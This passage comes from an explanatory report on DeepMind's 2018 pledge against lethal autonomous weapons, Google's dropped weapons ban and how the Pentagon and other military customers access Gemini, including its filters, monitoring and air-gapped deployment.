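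General-purpose models are also missing from the pledge. In 2018 a company would normally have had to adapt an AI system for use in a weapon, and the people asked to do it would have known. A customer could use a model like Gemini in a weapon without its developer ever deciding to adapt it. The pledge doesn't require signatories to restrict such uses in their contracts, ask customers about their plans or keep any way of checking how their models are used. Nor does it cover what happens when a signatory merges with an organisation that hasn't signed.

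Nobody monitors compliance with the pledge, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed, thought it could sway public opinion by shaming companies that develop the weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global AI experts sign agreement aimed at avoiding dangers of artificial intelligence*. Shame could in principle restrain signatories too, but it works only when outsiders can find out what a company has supplied, which is difficult if the customer is an army working in secret.

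The pledge has no end date and no procedure for withdrawing. Turner proposes that a signatory who works for a company selling unrestricted AI to the military should explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, announce that they no longer hold to it, or resign. That is a reasonable standard of candour, but the signatories never agreed to explain themselves.

### The narrow reading: do not build these weapons

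On a narrow reading, signatories promised to stay out of projects whose purpose is to make or use lethal autonomous weapons. They may sell AI to an army and are not responsible if the army later uses it for something they would have refused to work on.

The wording is good evidence for this. Everything signatories promise to avoid relates to lethal autonomous weapons, not to armed forces or weapons in general. According to the opening lines, some military uses of AI are legitimate. The Institute described people "Promising Not to Develop" the weapons in its headline, and summarised the pledge in its release as a vow "never to develop them".

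At least one specialist publication read the pledge this narrowly at the time and saw a large gap in it. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) pointed out that DeepMind could still work for the military under the pledge, and could even apply a system like AlphaGo to classifying images. It added that such work helps the military as an institution become more lethal.

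Lucid, another company that signed, said it would "not allow use of any AI technology it creates for weaponry". This wording is much clearer than the pledge about use by customers, and it covers every kind of weapon. DeepMind could have used similar language if it had wanted to make the same promise. But Lucid gave this statement as its reason for signing, so it may have thought the pledge had a similar aim.

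### The broad reading: do not supply those who do

The broad reading also forbids signatories to provide technology to people who build or use lethal autonomous weapons, at least when the technology could help them do so. The best evidence for this reading is the word "support". Signatories had already promised not to "participate in" development, manufacture, trade or use, so "support" would add nothing if it covered only people who work on a weapon. Its ordinary meaning includes help from outside, such as money, parts or software.

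The words "trade" and "use" also suggest a wider reading, since a promise that concerned only building could have stopped at development and manufacture. The pledge's stated aim of stigmatising these weapons and preventing an arms race supports that reading too, because a company that supplies the software can speed up an arms race as much as one that assembles the drones.

Turner makes the fullest argument for this reading in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer version of the essay about leaving the lab. Turner considers the defence that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons in a contract isn't the same as actively supporting them, and replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Turner argues that a company cannot plead ignorance of what happens next if it supplies its best AI to a military seeking such weapons and gives up the power to restrict their use.

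The argument about deliberate ignorance is persuasive, because a supplier that could have kept some control and chose not to is partly responsible for its own lack of knowledge. But Turner's conclusion that senior signatories must resign also requires that working for Google supports the weapons, not just that Google's sale does. That seems plausible for someone who leads the development of the model, as Dean did with Gemini, and much less so for a researcher who uses AI to study proteins. The pledge gives no guidance on where between these two cases an employee becomes responsible.

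The broad reading can also cover too much. If any contribution that might help counts as support, then openly publishing AI research would break the pledge, even though this is part of the job for most of the academics who signed it. A sensible version therefore needs some limit, such as requiring that the supplier knew the intended use or did nothing to reduce an obvious risk.

The pledge is most naturally read as forbidding signatories from knowingly supplying technology for a lethal autonomous weapon, even if they build no part of it. If the pledge forbade only building such weapons, the word "support" would be redundant. It is also hard to read as a ban on all military sales, because it names one kind of weapon. The text leaves open whether a signatory may supply a general-purpose model without knowing how the customer will use it.

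Signatories have done little to settle which reading of the pledge is right. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing the AI company Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Dean shared the 2018 pledge again on social media (TelecomLive, *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*). According to AI Directory, he wrote that his position had not changed. So Dean considered the promise current, but opposing the weapons is compatible with either reading. He left Google that August after 27 years (Hsiao, 2026, *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure*). Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge but conceded that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal.

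### What the Future of Life Institute has said since

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge, is the obvious body to explain what "support" means, but it does not appear to have commented publicly on signatories whose employers sell AI to armed forces. Its most relevant publication is *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*, dated 27 February 2026. In it, Tegmark praised Anthropic, OpenAI and leading researchers for opposing killing without meaningful human control, and called on "all AI companies to follow suit". The statement does not mention Google or the pledge, and it was published two months before the press reported Google's classified agreement.

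The Future of Life Institute's next newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, noted that employees at Google and OpenAI had supported Anthropic's limits. It also questioned whether the Pentagon would respect the limits OpenAI said it shared, since OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It did not discuss whether Google employees who had signed the pledge had any particular duty.

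In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed the pledge among its most important open letters and invited people to sign, but it has campaigned mainly for legislation. In the February statement Tegmark argued that people's rights and safety should not depend on what a company decides, and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. In September the Institute co-sponsored the New York forum where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations. This focus makes sense because a law would also bind companies that never signed, but campaigning for one doesn't settle whether the existing signatories are keeping their promise.

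## How did Google's company-wide ban on weapons work begin and end?

Google banned weapons work in its AI Principles, which Pichai published on 7 June 2018, about six weeks before DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge. Google itself never signed the pledge. People often confuse the ban with DeepMind's two promises, but it applied to the whole company, including Google Cloud, and covered weapons in general, whereas the pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The ban was company policy, so Google could drop it without asking anyone, and it did so in February 2025.

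### Project Maven

The ban resulted from a dispute over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. The project started with drone video because American drones recorded far more footage each day than analysts could watch. Maven's software would identify vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and help the military track people entering and leaving different places.

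Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. Conger and Cameron made it public in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, a report for the news site Gizmodo. News of the contract had spread on an internal mailing list the week before, and some employees were outraged.

Google replied that it was only supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for use on unclassified data. A spokesperson said that people would review the images the software picked out, and that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". The claim about human review may well have been accurate, but the claim about non-offensive uses is harder to accept. Although software that finds a vehicle doesn't fire at it, finding the vehicle is a necessary step in attacking it. The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017,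 and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the footage analysis as part of "targeting workflows".

About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the Maven contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology, and several resigned. Management resisted at first. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This fell short of the cancellation the petition had asked for. Maven had been part of Greene's effort to win government work for the cloud business, which now sells Gemini to the Pentagon.

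### DeepMind's part in the dispute

DeepMind's executives said they were "completely opposed to military and surveillance work", and employees at the lab protested against the Pentagon contract, according to *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, a New York Times article from May 2018. The executives' position went well beyond the pledge that DeepMind and its founders signed seven weeks later.

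The same article reported that the 2014 acquisition agreement ruled out military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology. It came from a different news organisation and appeared six years before TIME used similar words, so "surveillance" is less likely to have been one reporter's mistake, although both outlets may have heard the phrase from the same people.

There is no public evidence that DeepMind supplied anything for Maven. TensorFlow came from Google Brain, so the 2014 condition on DeepMind's technology probably did not apply. DeepMind's staff could object as Google employees, but they could not say that Google was breaking its agreement with them. To stop a contract like Maven, they needed a rule that covered the rest of the company.

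Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, later had some part in applying such a rule. After the Maven dispute, Google formed a small internal group that vetted particular projects, and he served on it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2019). It is unclear whether the group could block a contract or only advise on it.

### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Google published the principles in a post that set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then listed four entries under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue".

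The first entry excluded technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was only a material risk of harm, Google could proceed if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks" and added suitable safety constraints. Google made that judgment itself, so a contract it badly wanted might well pass.

The other three entries were flat exclusions. Google would not design or deploy:

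- weapons, or anything else whose main purpose or use is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance technology that breaches "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

No benefit could justify an exception to these bans. Even if Google had decided that a new missile would save thousands of lives, the ban on weapons work would have kept it from building the missile's guidance software.

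The exclusions left room for argument, and they probably would not have stopped Maven. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to sort video, and that it facilitated injury only indirectly because an analyst and then an officer came between it and any strike. A critic could have answered that sorting the video was a step towards choosing targets. The surveillance exclusion would not have settled the matter either, since armies have long watched their enemies from the air and few governments regard this as a breach of accepted norms. Google could probably have renewed the contract and claimed to be following its principles, but it had decided not to renew before it published them.

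Another problem was that the words "design or deploy" describe what Google does, but a customer might build a weapon with software that Google had sold it for something else. Google made a looser commitment about such uses, saying it would "work to limit" harmful applications and consider, among other things, whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom solution.

Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", but it set up no outside check on them. In hindsight, two objections to this were justified. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how Google or Alphabet would be accountable for following the principles. A critique in The Conversation called for independent oversight and a way for people harmed by Google's AI to bring a claim.

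### The military work that continued

Google said in the same post that it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other fields. It named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to look for more. The weapons ban was therefore much narrower than the 2014 condition as Hassabis described it.

The principles had some effect on sales. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. It also said it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. The withdrawal is good evidence that Google took the principles into account, but Google may have had little chance of winning.

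Google was back in military cloud computing by December 2022, when the Pentagon chose it, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a programme worth up to $9 billion in total. Google's weapons ban was still in force, but renting computing power to a military did not obviously break it, because most of what a military does with computers has nothing to do with weapons.

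### What changed in February 2025

On 15 January 2025, Google's principles page still listed all four exclusions. Below them was a sentence that had not been in the 2018 post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." The same sentence closes the list in Google's *AI Principles*, a version the company issued in 2024. Employees therefore had some warning that the list could change, though they might as easily have expected Google to add exclusions as to remove them.

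Google removed the list less than three weeks later. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the revision on 4 February in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. Much of the post concerns an annual report and an update to Google's safety framework. They then write that Google is updating its principles "to focus on three core tenets", citing global competition in AI and a belief that democracies should lead. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in the post, so readers would have had to compare the old page with the new one to learn that Google had dropped its ban on either.

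The table compares the 2018 principles with their replacement, Google's *Our AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded if their main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help to | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No exclusion |
| Risk of harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks, with safety constraints | Likely benefits must "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
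| International law and human rights | Excluded if the technology's purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The balancing clause largely survived, but it now covers much more. In 2018 it applied only to projects that the flat exclusions did not rule out. Since 2025 Google has been free to weigh a weapon's benefits and risks as it would any other product's. If Google concludes that the benefits are much greater, nothing in the principles prevents the sale.

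The language about international law and human rights does not replace what Google removed. The 2018 list had separate entries for weapons and for breaches of international law, so it excluded even legal weapons. A company that promises only to respect the law can sell legal weapons, and the laws of war permit many weapons and allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers.

The 2018 principles already required human direction and control, so the promise of human oversight also adds less than it seems to. It does add a purpose for the oversight, which is to keep AI in line with "user goals, social responsibility" and the principles of law and human rights. When the user is an army, its goals may include finding and killing people. Google does not explain in the new principles what it would do if a user's goals conflicted with social responsibility.

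Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". One of the factors from 2018 was similar. They did not say how this would count, but presumably Google would be more willing to sell an army the same Gemini that everyone else can buy than to build it a targeting system. If so, the distinction favours the kind of sale that Google Cloud makes most often.

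Google does not seem to have changed the wording since. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies, had recorded no change to the principles by October 2026, six months after the press reported the classified agreement.

### How human rights groups responded

By 6 February, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had both condemned the revision. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines were no substitute for enforceable law, since an industry leader could suddenly drop its own prohibitions. It also warned that militaries using AI may rely on incomplete or faulty data, which puts civilians at greater risk, and that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions.

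Human Rights Watch conceded that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but said workers had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. DeepMind staff, for example, argued in their May 2024 letter that military work went against Google's stated principles. Employees can no longer object to a weapons contract on the grounds that it breaches company policy.

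Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) is more specific about the danger. It quotes Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi as saying that the change lets Google sell products that power mass surveillance, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", and software that generates targets. A signature strike is an attack on people whose behaviour looks suspicious, when the attacker may not know who they are. Amnesty called on Google to reverse the decision and on governments to pass binding rules. It is less certain that the old principles would have kept Google out of all three uses. But to sell target-generating software under the old wording, Google would at least have had to argue that a list of targets does not "directly" facilitate injury, which was also the question with Maven.

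Others focused on the change in wording. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) said a "clear and bold commitment" had given way to an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". According to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, said the removal was erasing the work of many people in ethical AI and activism at the company.

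The change also had defenders outside Google. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away". It added that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had removed their own restrictions on military work in 2024, and that defence contractors such as Palantir and Anduril had taken on such work while Google stayed out. This is a fair point about how little one company's abstention achieves, but it doesn't explain why Google also needed to drop its surveillance exclusion, which had applied only to surveillance that violates accepted norms.

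### What DeepMind had been relying on

DeepMind had adopted the same exclusions for itself. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, September 2022) presented the lab's Operating Principles, under which DeepMind would not pursue the same four kinds of technology as on Google's list, in the same order, including weapons. It described the principles as "consistent with Google's AI Principles" and as central to DeepMind's decisions since its founding. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab, but it is unclear whether the Operating Principles survived the 2023 merger, and Hassabis and Manyika did not mention them in their 2025 post. Even if the lab still has them, they governed DeepMind's own projects and not what Google Cloud sells.

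The company-wide ban therefore mattered more to the lab than it may have seemed. By 2025 the 2014 condition had no known body to enforce it, and the 2018 pledge covered only one kind of weapon and had never bound Google as a company. Google's ban was the only published rule of the three that applied to the people negotiating cloud contracts. A researcher worried about where Gemini might end up could reasonably have found it more reassuring than either of DeepMind's own promises.

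The weapons ban was also the easiest of the three promises to undo. Changing a contract normally requires both parties' agreement, though that offered less protection once Google owned DeepMind, and Google cannot rewrite a pledge that another organisation published. Google could remove the weapons ban by editing a web page, without the consent of DeepMind, its employees or anyone outside the company. Hassabis, DeepMind's leader, put his name to the announcement rather than publicly objecting, but nobody has disclosed whether he proposed the change, accepted it reluctantly or could have stopped it.

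Google could fairly reply that every company revises its policies, and that in 2018 it had promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". That is a good defence against the charge of breaking a contract, but a weaker answer to employees who had joined or stayed partly because of the ban. The 2026 union drive at DeepMind's London office "really traces back" to the February 2025 deletion of the ban, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

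## Which military and intelligence customers can use Gemini, and how does it reach them?

The Pentagon is Gemini's best-documented military customer. Its staff have had access to the model on unclassified computers since December 2025, and the April 2026 agreement extends it to classified networks. There is less evidence about other customers. Google has clearance to run Gemini for American intelligence agencies, and Israel's armed forces have reportedly sought access to it. Britain's defence ministry and NATO have bought Google cloud systems that can run Gemini, but Google's cloud also provides storage, databases and computing power, so a customer can buy it without using Gemini.

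### The July 2025 contract

On 14 July 2025, five months after Google dropped its weapons ban, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to Google's contract at signing, according to the award notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

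Under the notice, Google is to provide "prototype frontier AI capabilities" in both "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" roughly means office work. The estimated completion date is July 2026, but the contract database HigherGov lists a two-year term, so the work may still be going on. The classified agreement amended an existing Pentagon contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. That contract was quite possibly the one in this notice.

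More detail emerged in September 2026 from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept, which produced more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Biddle reports that the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

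All four contracts provide for the companies to exchange information with the Pentagon as well as build software. According to a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, the companies were also to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers that their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Her objection is reasonable if the Pentagon relies on those forecasts alone, but it would be odd for a customer not to ask the manufacturer about risks at all.

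Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on AI for surveillance, targeting and killing. The passages The Intercept quotes are good evidence of close cooperation but weaker evidence about targeting, because they state broad aims shared by four companies and do not show what Google delivered. The Intercept was still waiting for Google's documents on classified networks when it published.

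### GenAI.mil

The War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its first model. The site works much like a commercial chatbot. Google Cloud (2025) described it as a service to help three million civilian and military staff with unclassified work. Gemini is cleared there for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Staff therefore may not enter classified material.

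Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in a memo that they could use the service for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported that Hegseth also said, in a video the same day, that the software would help the military quickly analyse video and imagery. This launch-day prediction does not show that anyone has since used GenAI.mil to study battlefield footage.

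The site had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Nearly all of those 1.5 million people must have been using Gemini, because ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join the site until 31 August 2026. The documented uses are mundane. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) mentions job descriptions and reports to Congress. Hassabis's version of the 2014 condition ruled out even this kind of paperwork.

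In March 2026 Google also began offering Gemini agents to the Pentagon's roughly three million staff, again on unclassified systems. An agent could, for example, collect figures from a set of documents and turn them into a draft budget by itself. It is unclear how many staff can use these agents. A Pentagon team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July, but in September an unnamed official complained, "I can't build agents." The official also couldn't use GenAI.mil from an email inbox, and reported doing in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account what took four hours on government systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes both accounts. Both could be accurate if the Pentagon has given agents to some units before others.

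### American intelligence agencies

In 2020 the CIA chose Google as one of five companies that could compete for cloud orders from the intelligence agencies. In April 2024 the government authorised Google's air-gapped cloud, which runs with no connection to the internet or to Google, to host those agencies' Secret and Top Secret work. Palmer's announcement, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, lists AI tools for translation, transcription and reading scanned text, but does not mention Gemini.

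A 2024 SC Media brief said defence and intelligence agencies were expected to get Gemini through the same cloud, and Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* later reported that the model had been cleared for secret and top-secret work. Gemini needs this kind of clearance before an agency can use it for such work, but the agency may never use it. No public record appears to name an intelligence agency that runs Gemini on secret data.

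Some intelligence staff probably use Gemini for unclassified work. The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are parts of the Pentagon, and Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil as a platform for "every member" of the department. Analysts at those agencies can therefore use Gemini like any other Pentagon employee, unless their agencies bar them from the platform.

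### Israel's defence ministry and armed forces

Google and Amazon have shared Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, since 2021. Google's staff have protested against it for years. In April 2024, TIME reported on a draft contract showing that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud and wanted help giving more of its units access. Google Cloud includes AI services, but the draft contract doesn't show whether the ministry could use Gemini.

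Two later Washington Post reports do concern Gemini. The first, published in January 2025 and based on internal Google documents, said that a Google employee had asked in November 2024 for Israel's military to have access to Gemini, because the military wanted to build an assistant that could process documents and audio. The request is evidence that the military wanted the model, but not that Google agreed.

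The second report, in February 2026, described a former employee's whistleblower complaint. According to the complaint, someone using an Israeli military email address asked Google's support staff in July 2024 for help making Gemini better at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google answered that it had given only ordinary help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. That sum suggests a trial rather than a working system. But if the complaint is accurate, Google's weapons ban was still in force when someone connected with an army was testing Gemini on the kind of task that Project Maven performed.

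### Britain, NATO and Singapore

In September 2025 Google Cloud won a £400 million contract to build a secure cloud for Britain's Ministry of Defence. That November, NATO's communications agency bought Google's air-gapped cloud for a training and analysis centre in Poland. Both customers said they wanted AI as well as storage and computing power. Gemini runs on Google's air-gapped cloud, so NATO could probably add it easily, and the British ministry may be able to as well. But both purchases are of cloud systems, and neither proves that the customer has Gemini.

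The evidence for Singapore is more direct. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a technical agency of Singapore's defence ministry, among the first organisations to adopt Gemini on machines at their own sites. How the agency uses the model isn't public.

### How a request reaches Gemini

Using Gemini involves roughly the same steps for every customer. A person or program sends a request to the computers that run the model, where filters may block it. If they don't, Gemini answers or refuses, depending on how Google trained it. Filters may then check the answer before it goes back to the user.

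Programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another without a person at a keyboard. The customer gets the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need in order to copy the model. What Google can see depends mostly on where the computers are and what the contract lets its staff view.

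| | Google's public cloud | Government cloud | Air-gapped machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | Google, in its own data centres | Google, in data centres that meet government security rules | Google owns it, but the machines are at the customer's site |
| Who sees the prompts | The customer, and sometimes Google's staff | The customer; Google's access depends on an unpublished contract | The customer, and possibly the people who run the machines |
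| Who can change the filters | The customer, for most of them | Probably the customer or Google at its request | The customer or Google at its request, where the service allows it |
| Could Google notice a forbidden use? | Sometimes | Possibly, if the contract lets it look | Not from a distance |

### Through the public cloud

A public cloud customer sends requests over the internet to Google's data centres. Google could technically inspect every request, but its published rules limit when it does. Automated classifiers scan for suspicious activity. If they detect any, Google may keep the prompts for up to 90 days, have employees read them and, in serious cases, cut off the customer's access.

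Organisations with a negotiated contract, called a Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt from prompt logging by default, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. A defence ministry is much more likely to have such a contract than a small business. Google makes a partial exception for one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. It may log how all customers use that model, but it has no right to have a person read the logs of customers with Master Agreements.

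Google monitors the use of its competitors' models more closely than it normally monitors the use of Gemini. When it sells access to advanced models from Anthropic or OpenAI through its cloud, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the model's maker approves an exemption. Google could presumably apply the same system to military customers' use of Gemini.

Customers control most of Gemini's safety filters. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists four adjustable categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content". All four have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. The non-adjustable filters block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. None of these categories covers military use, so a request to count the trucks in an aerial photograph would probably pass all the filters even at their strictest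 settings.

Gemini's training may also lead it to refuse a request, and a customer cannot turn that off in the settings. The Pentagon evidently cares about refusals. A contract document obtained by The Intercept (2026) called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The lawsuit has revealed nothing similar about Gemini so far, though much of the record is still secret.

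### Through a government cloud

GenAI.mil uses a more restricted version of the same arrangement. Google runs Gemini for Government on its commercial cloud, which the Pentagon has authorised for Impact Level 5, rather than on an entirely separate set of computers. The model therefore stays with Google, and each prompt from a Pentagon employee passes through machines that Google runs.

Google could in principle detect a forbidden use on this route by running its usual classifiers over the prompts and having cleared employees read the flagged ones. The contract determines whether it may do so. Judging by the public rules for Master Agreement customers, it probably doesn't by default, and the Pentagon would have obvious reasons not to want a supplier reading its staff's questions.

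It is also unclear who sets the filters. Lopez calls the Pentagon's Gemini a "special version" but does not explain what is special about it. The Pentagon could presumably turn the adjustable filters on or off, as other customers can.

### On air-gapped machines

For secret work, Google can install racks of computers at a site the customer chooses. A production system needs at least four racks, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, and prices for an evaluation system start at $300,000 a month. Google designed this air-gapped system to stay "disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, so it needs no link to Google. Google also sells Gemini on hardware at the customer's site that connects to a local network.

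Gemini probably reaches at least some of the Pentagon's classified networks through Google's air-gapped cloud. In May 2025 the cloud gained authorisation for Impact Level 6, which covers data up to Secret (Palmer, 2025). Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* includes Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Google last reviewed that list on 20 April 2026, a week before it signed the classified agreement.

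The standard contract is Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*. It shows what Google normally asks for, though the Pentagon may have negotiated different terms. Google keeps ownership of its models. Customers may use Gemini only through an API and may not download any part of it. They must guard the machines, report security breaches and delete the models when the contract ends. Gemini is available only on systems that Google operates, so Google's people may work at the site.

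The terms protect Google's property well but do much less to control how customers use the model. They incorporate Google's general policy on prohibited uses but contain nothing like the public cloud's system for detecting violations. If a customer disables or modifies the filters, or has Google do it, the customer alone is responsible for what the model then produces. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the classified agreement commits Google to adjusting its safety settings when the government asks.

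Google couldn't monitor prompts on such a system from its headquarters, because the prompts never leave the site. A Google engineer working there might notice a problem, but would need a security clearance and generally could not lawfully describe secret work to managers who lack one. Google would also have trouble stopping a use it objected to. It could withhold newer models, but the copy already on the machines would keep working until somebody at the site switched it off.

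### Is "only API access" a real limit?

Google has defended the classified agreement by describing it as API access to its commercial models. A spokesperson quoted by Parameter called access on "industry-standard practices and terms" a "responsible approach to supporting national security". This defense implies that the military can ask Gemini questions but doesn't have the model itself.

Not having the weights limits what the Pentagon can do with Gemini. It can't hand the model to a contractor, install it in a missile or freely retrain it to remove its refusals. A drone that has lost its radio link can't call an API, and four racks of hardware won't fit inside one. API access therefore makes it unlikely that Gemini will steer a weapon that hunts for people by itself, which is what many supporters of the 2018 pledge fear most.

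But an API that limits customers' access to the model doesn't limit how they use its answers. A targeting system could send surveillance reports to the API, collect suggested targets and pass them to an officer or another program, all without Gemini's weights. An API suits this better than a chat window because software can send thousands of requests without anyone typing them. The official who complained about GenAI.mil listed "no API access" as one reason it was less useful.

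Google can't necessarily see how customers use Gemini through an API. On an air-gapped system, the API runs inside the customer's building. The spokesperson's full phrase, "including on Google infrastructure", leaves room for access on other infrastructure. Even on its own machines, Google needs permission to read prompts, which large customers don't give by default. If the Israeli complaint is accurate, Google's support staff learned about the aerial video because the user wrote to them for help.

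API access would be a much better safeguard if Google also kept control of the filters, monitored use and could suspend the customer. Those are separate contract terms, and a supplier can offer an API without any of them.

### What is known about operational use

Almost all the public evidence of how the Pentagon uses Gemini concerns office work. There appears to be no public evidence that the Pentagon has used it to choose a target or carry out an attack. The contract's mention of "warfighting" and Gemini's clearance for secret data aren't enough to infer such use, since both are compatible with an officer using Gemini to summarise supply reports.

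The most relevant system is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of the project Google left in 2019. It ran on Anthropic's models until the Pentagon fell out with the company, and by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved it to other suppliers. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, Vincent reported. He mentioned Gemini only when arguing that the Pentagon shouldn't depend on one supplier, as an example of a model that might fall behind the best available. This suggests that Gemini wasn't prominent in Maven then, though Michael wasn't listing every model in use.

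Google has also turned down some work much closer to weapons. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed. The withdrawal doesn't affect what the Pentagon may do with a general-purpose model it already has.

Outsiders would struggle to find out if Gemini were used for targeting. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon, Google and six other companies to release their classified contracts in full. Warren's office (2026) said the Pentagon had by then published almost nothing about the limits those contracts place on military operations.

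## What does the April 2026 classified agreement allow and forbid?

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the classified agreement. Its terms are public mainly because The Information reported them on 28 April 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter. By that account, the Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it probably doesn't forbid either. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, another supplier, helps explain the terms and was still going on when Google signed.

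### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

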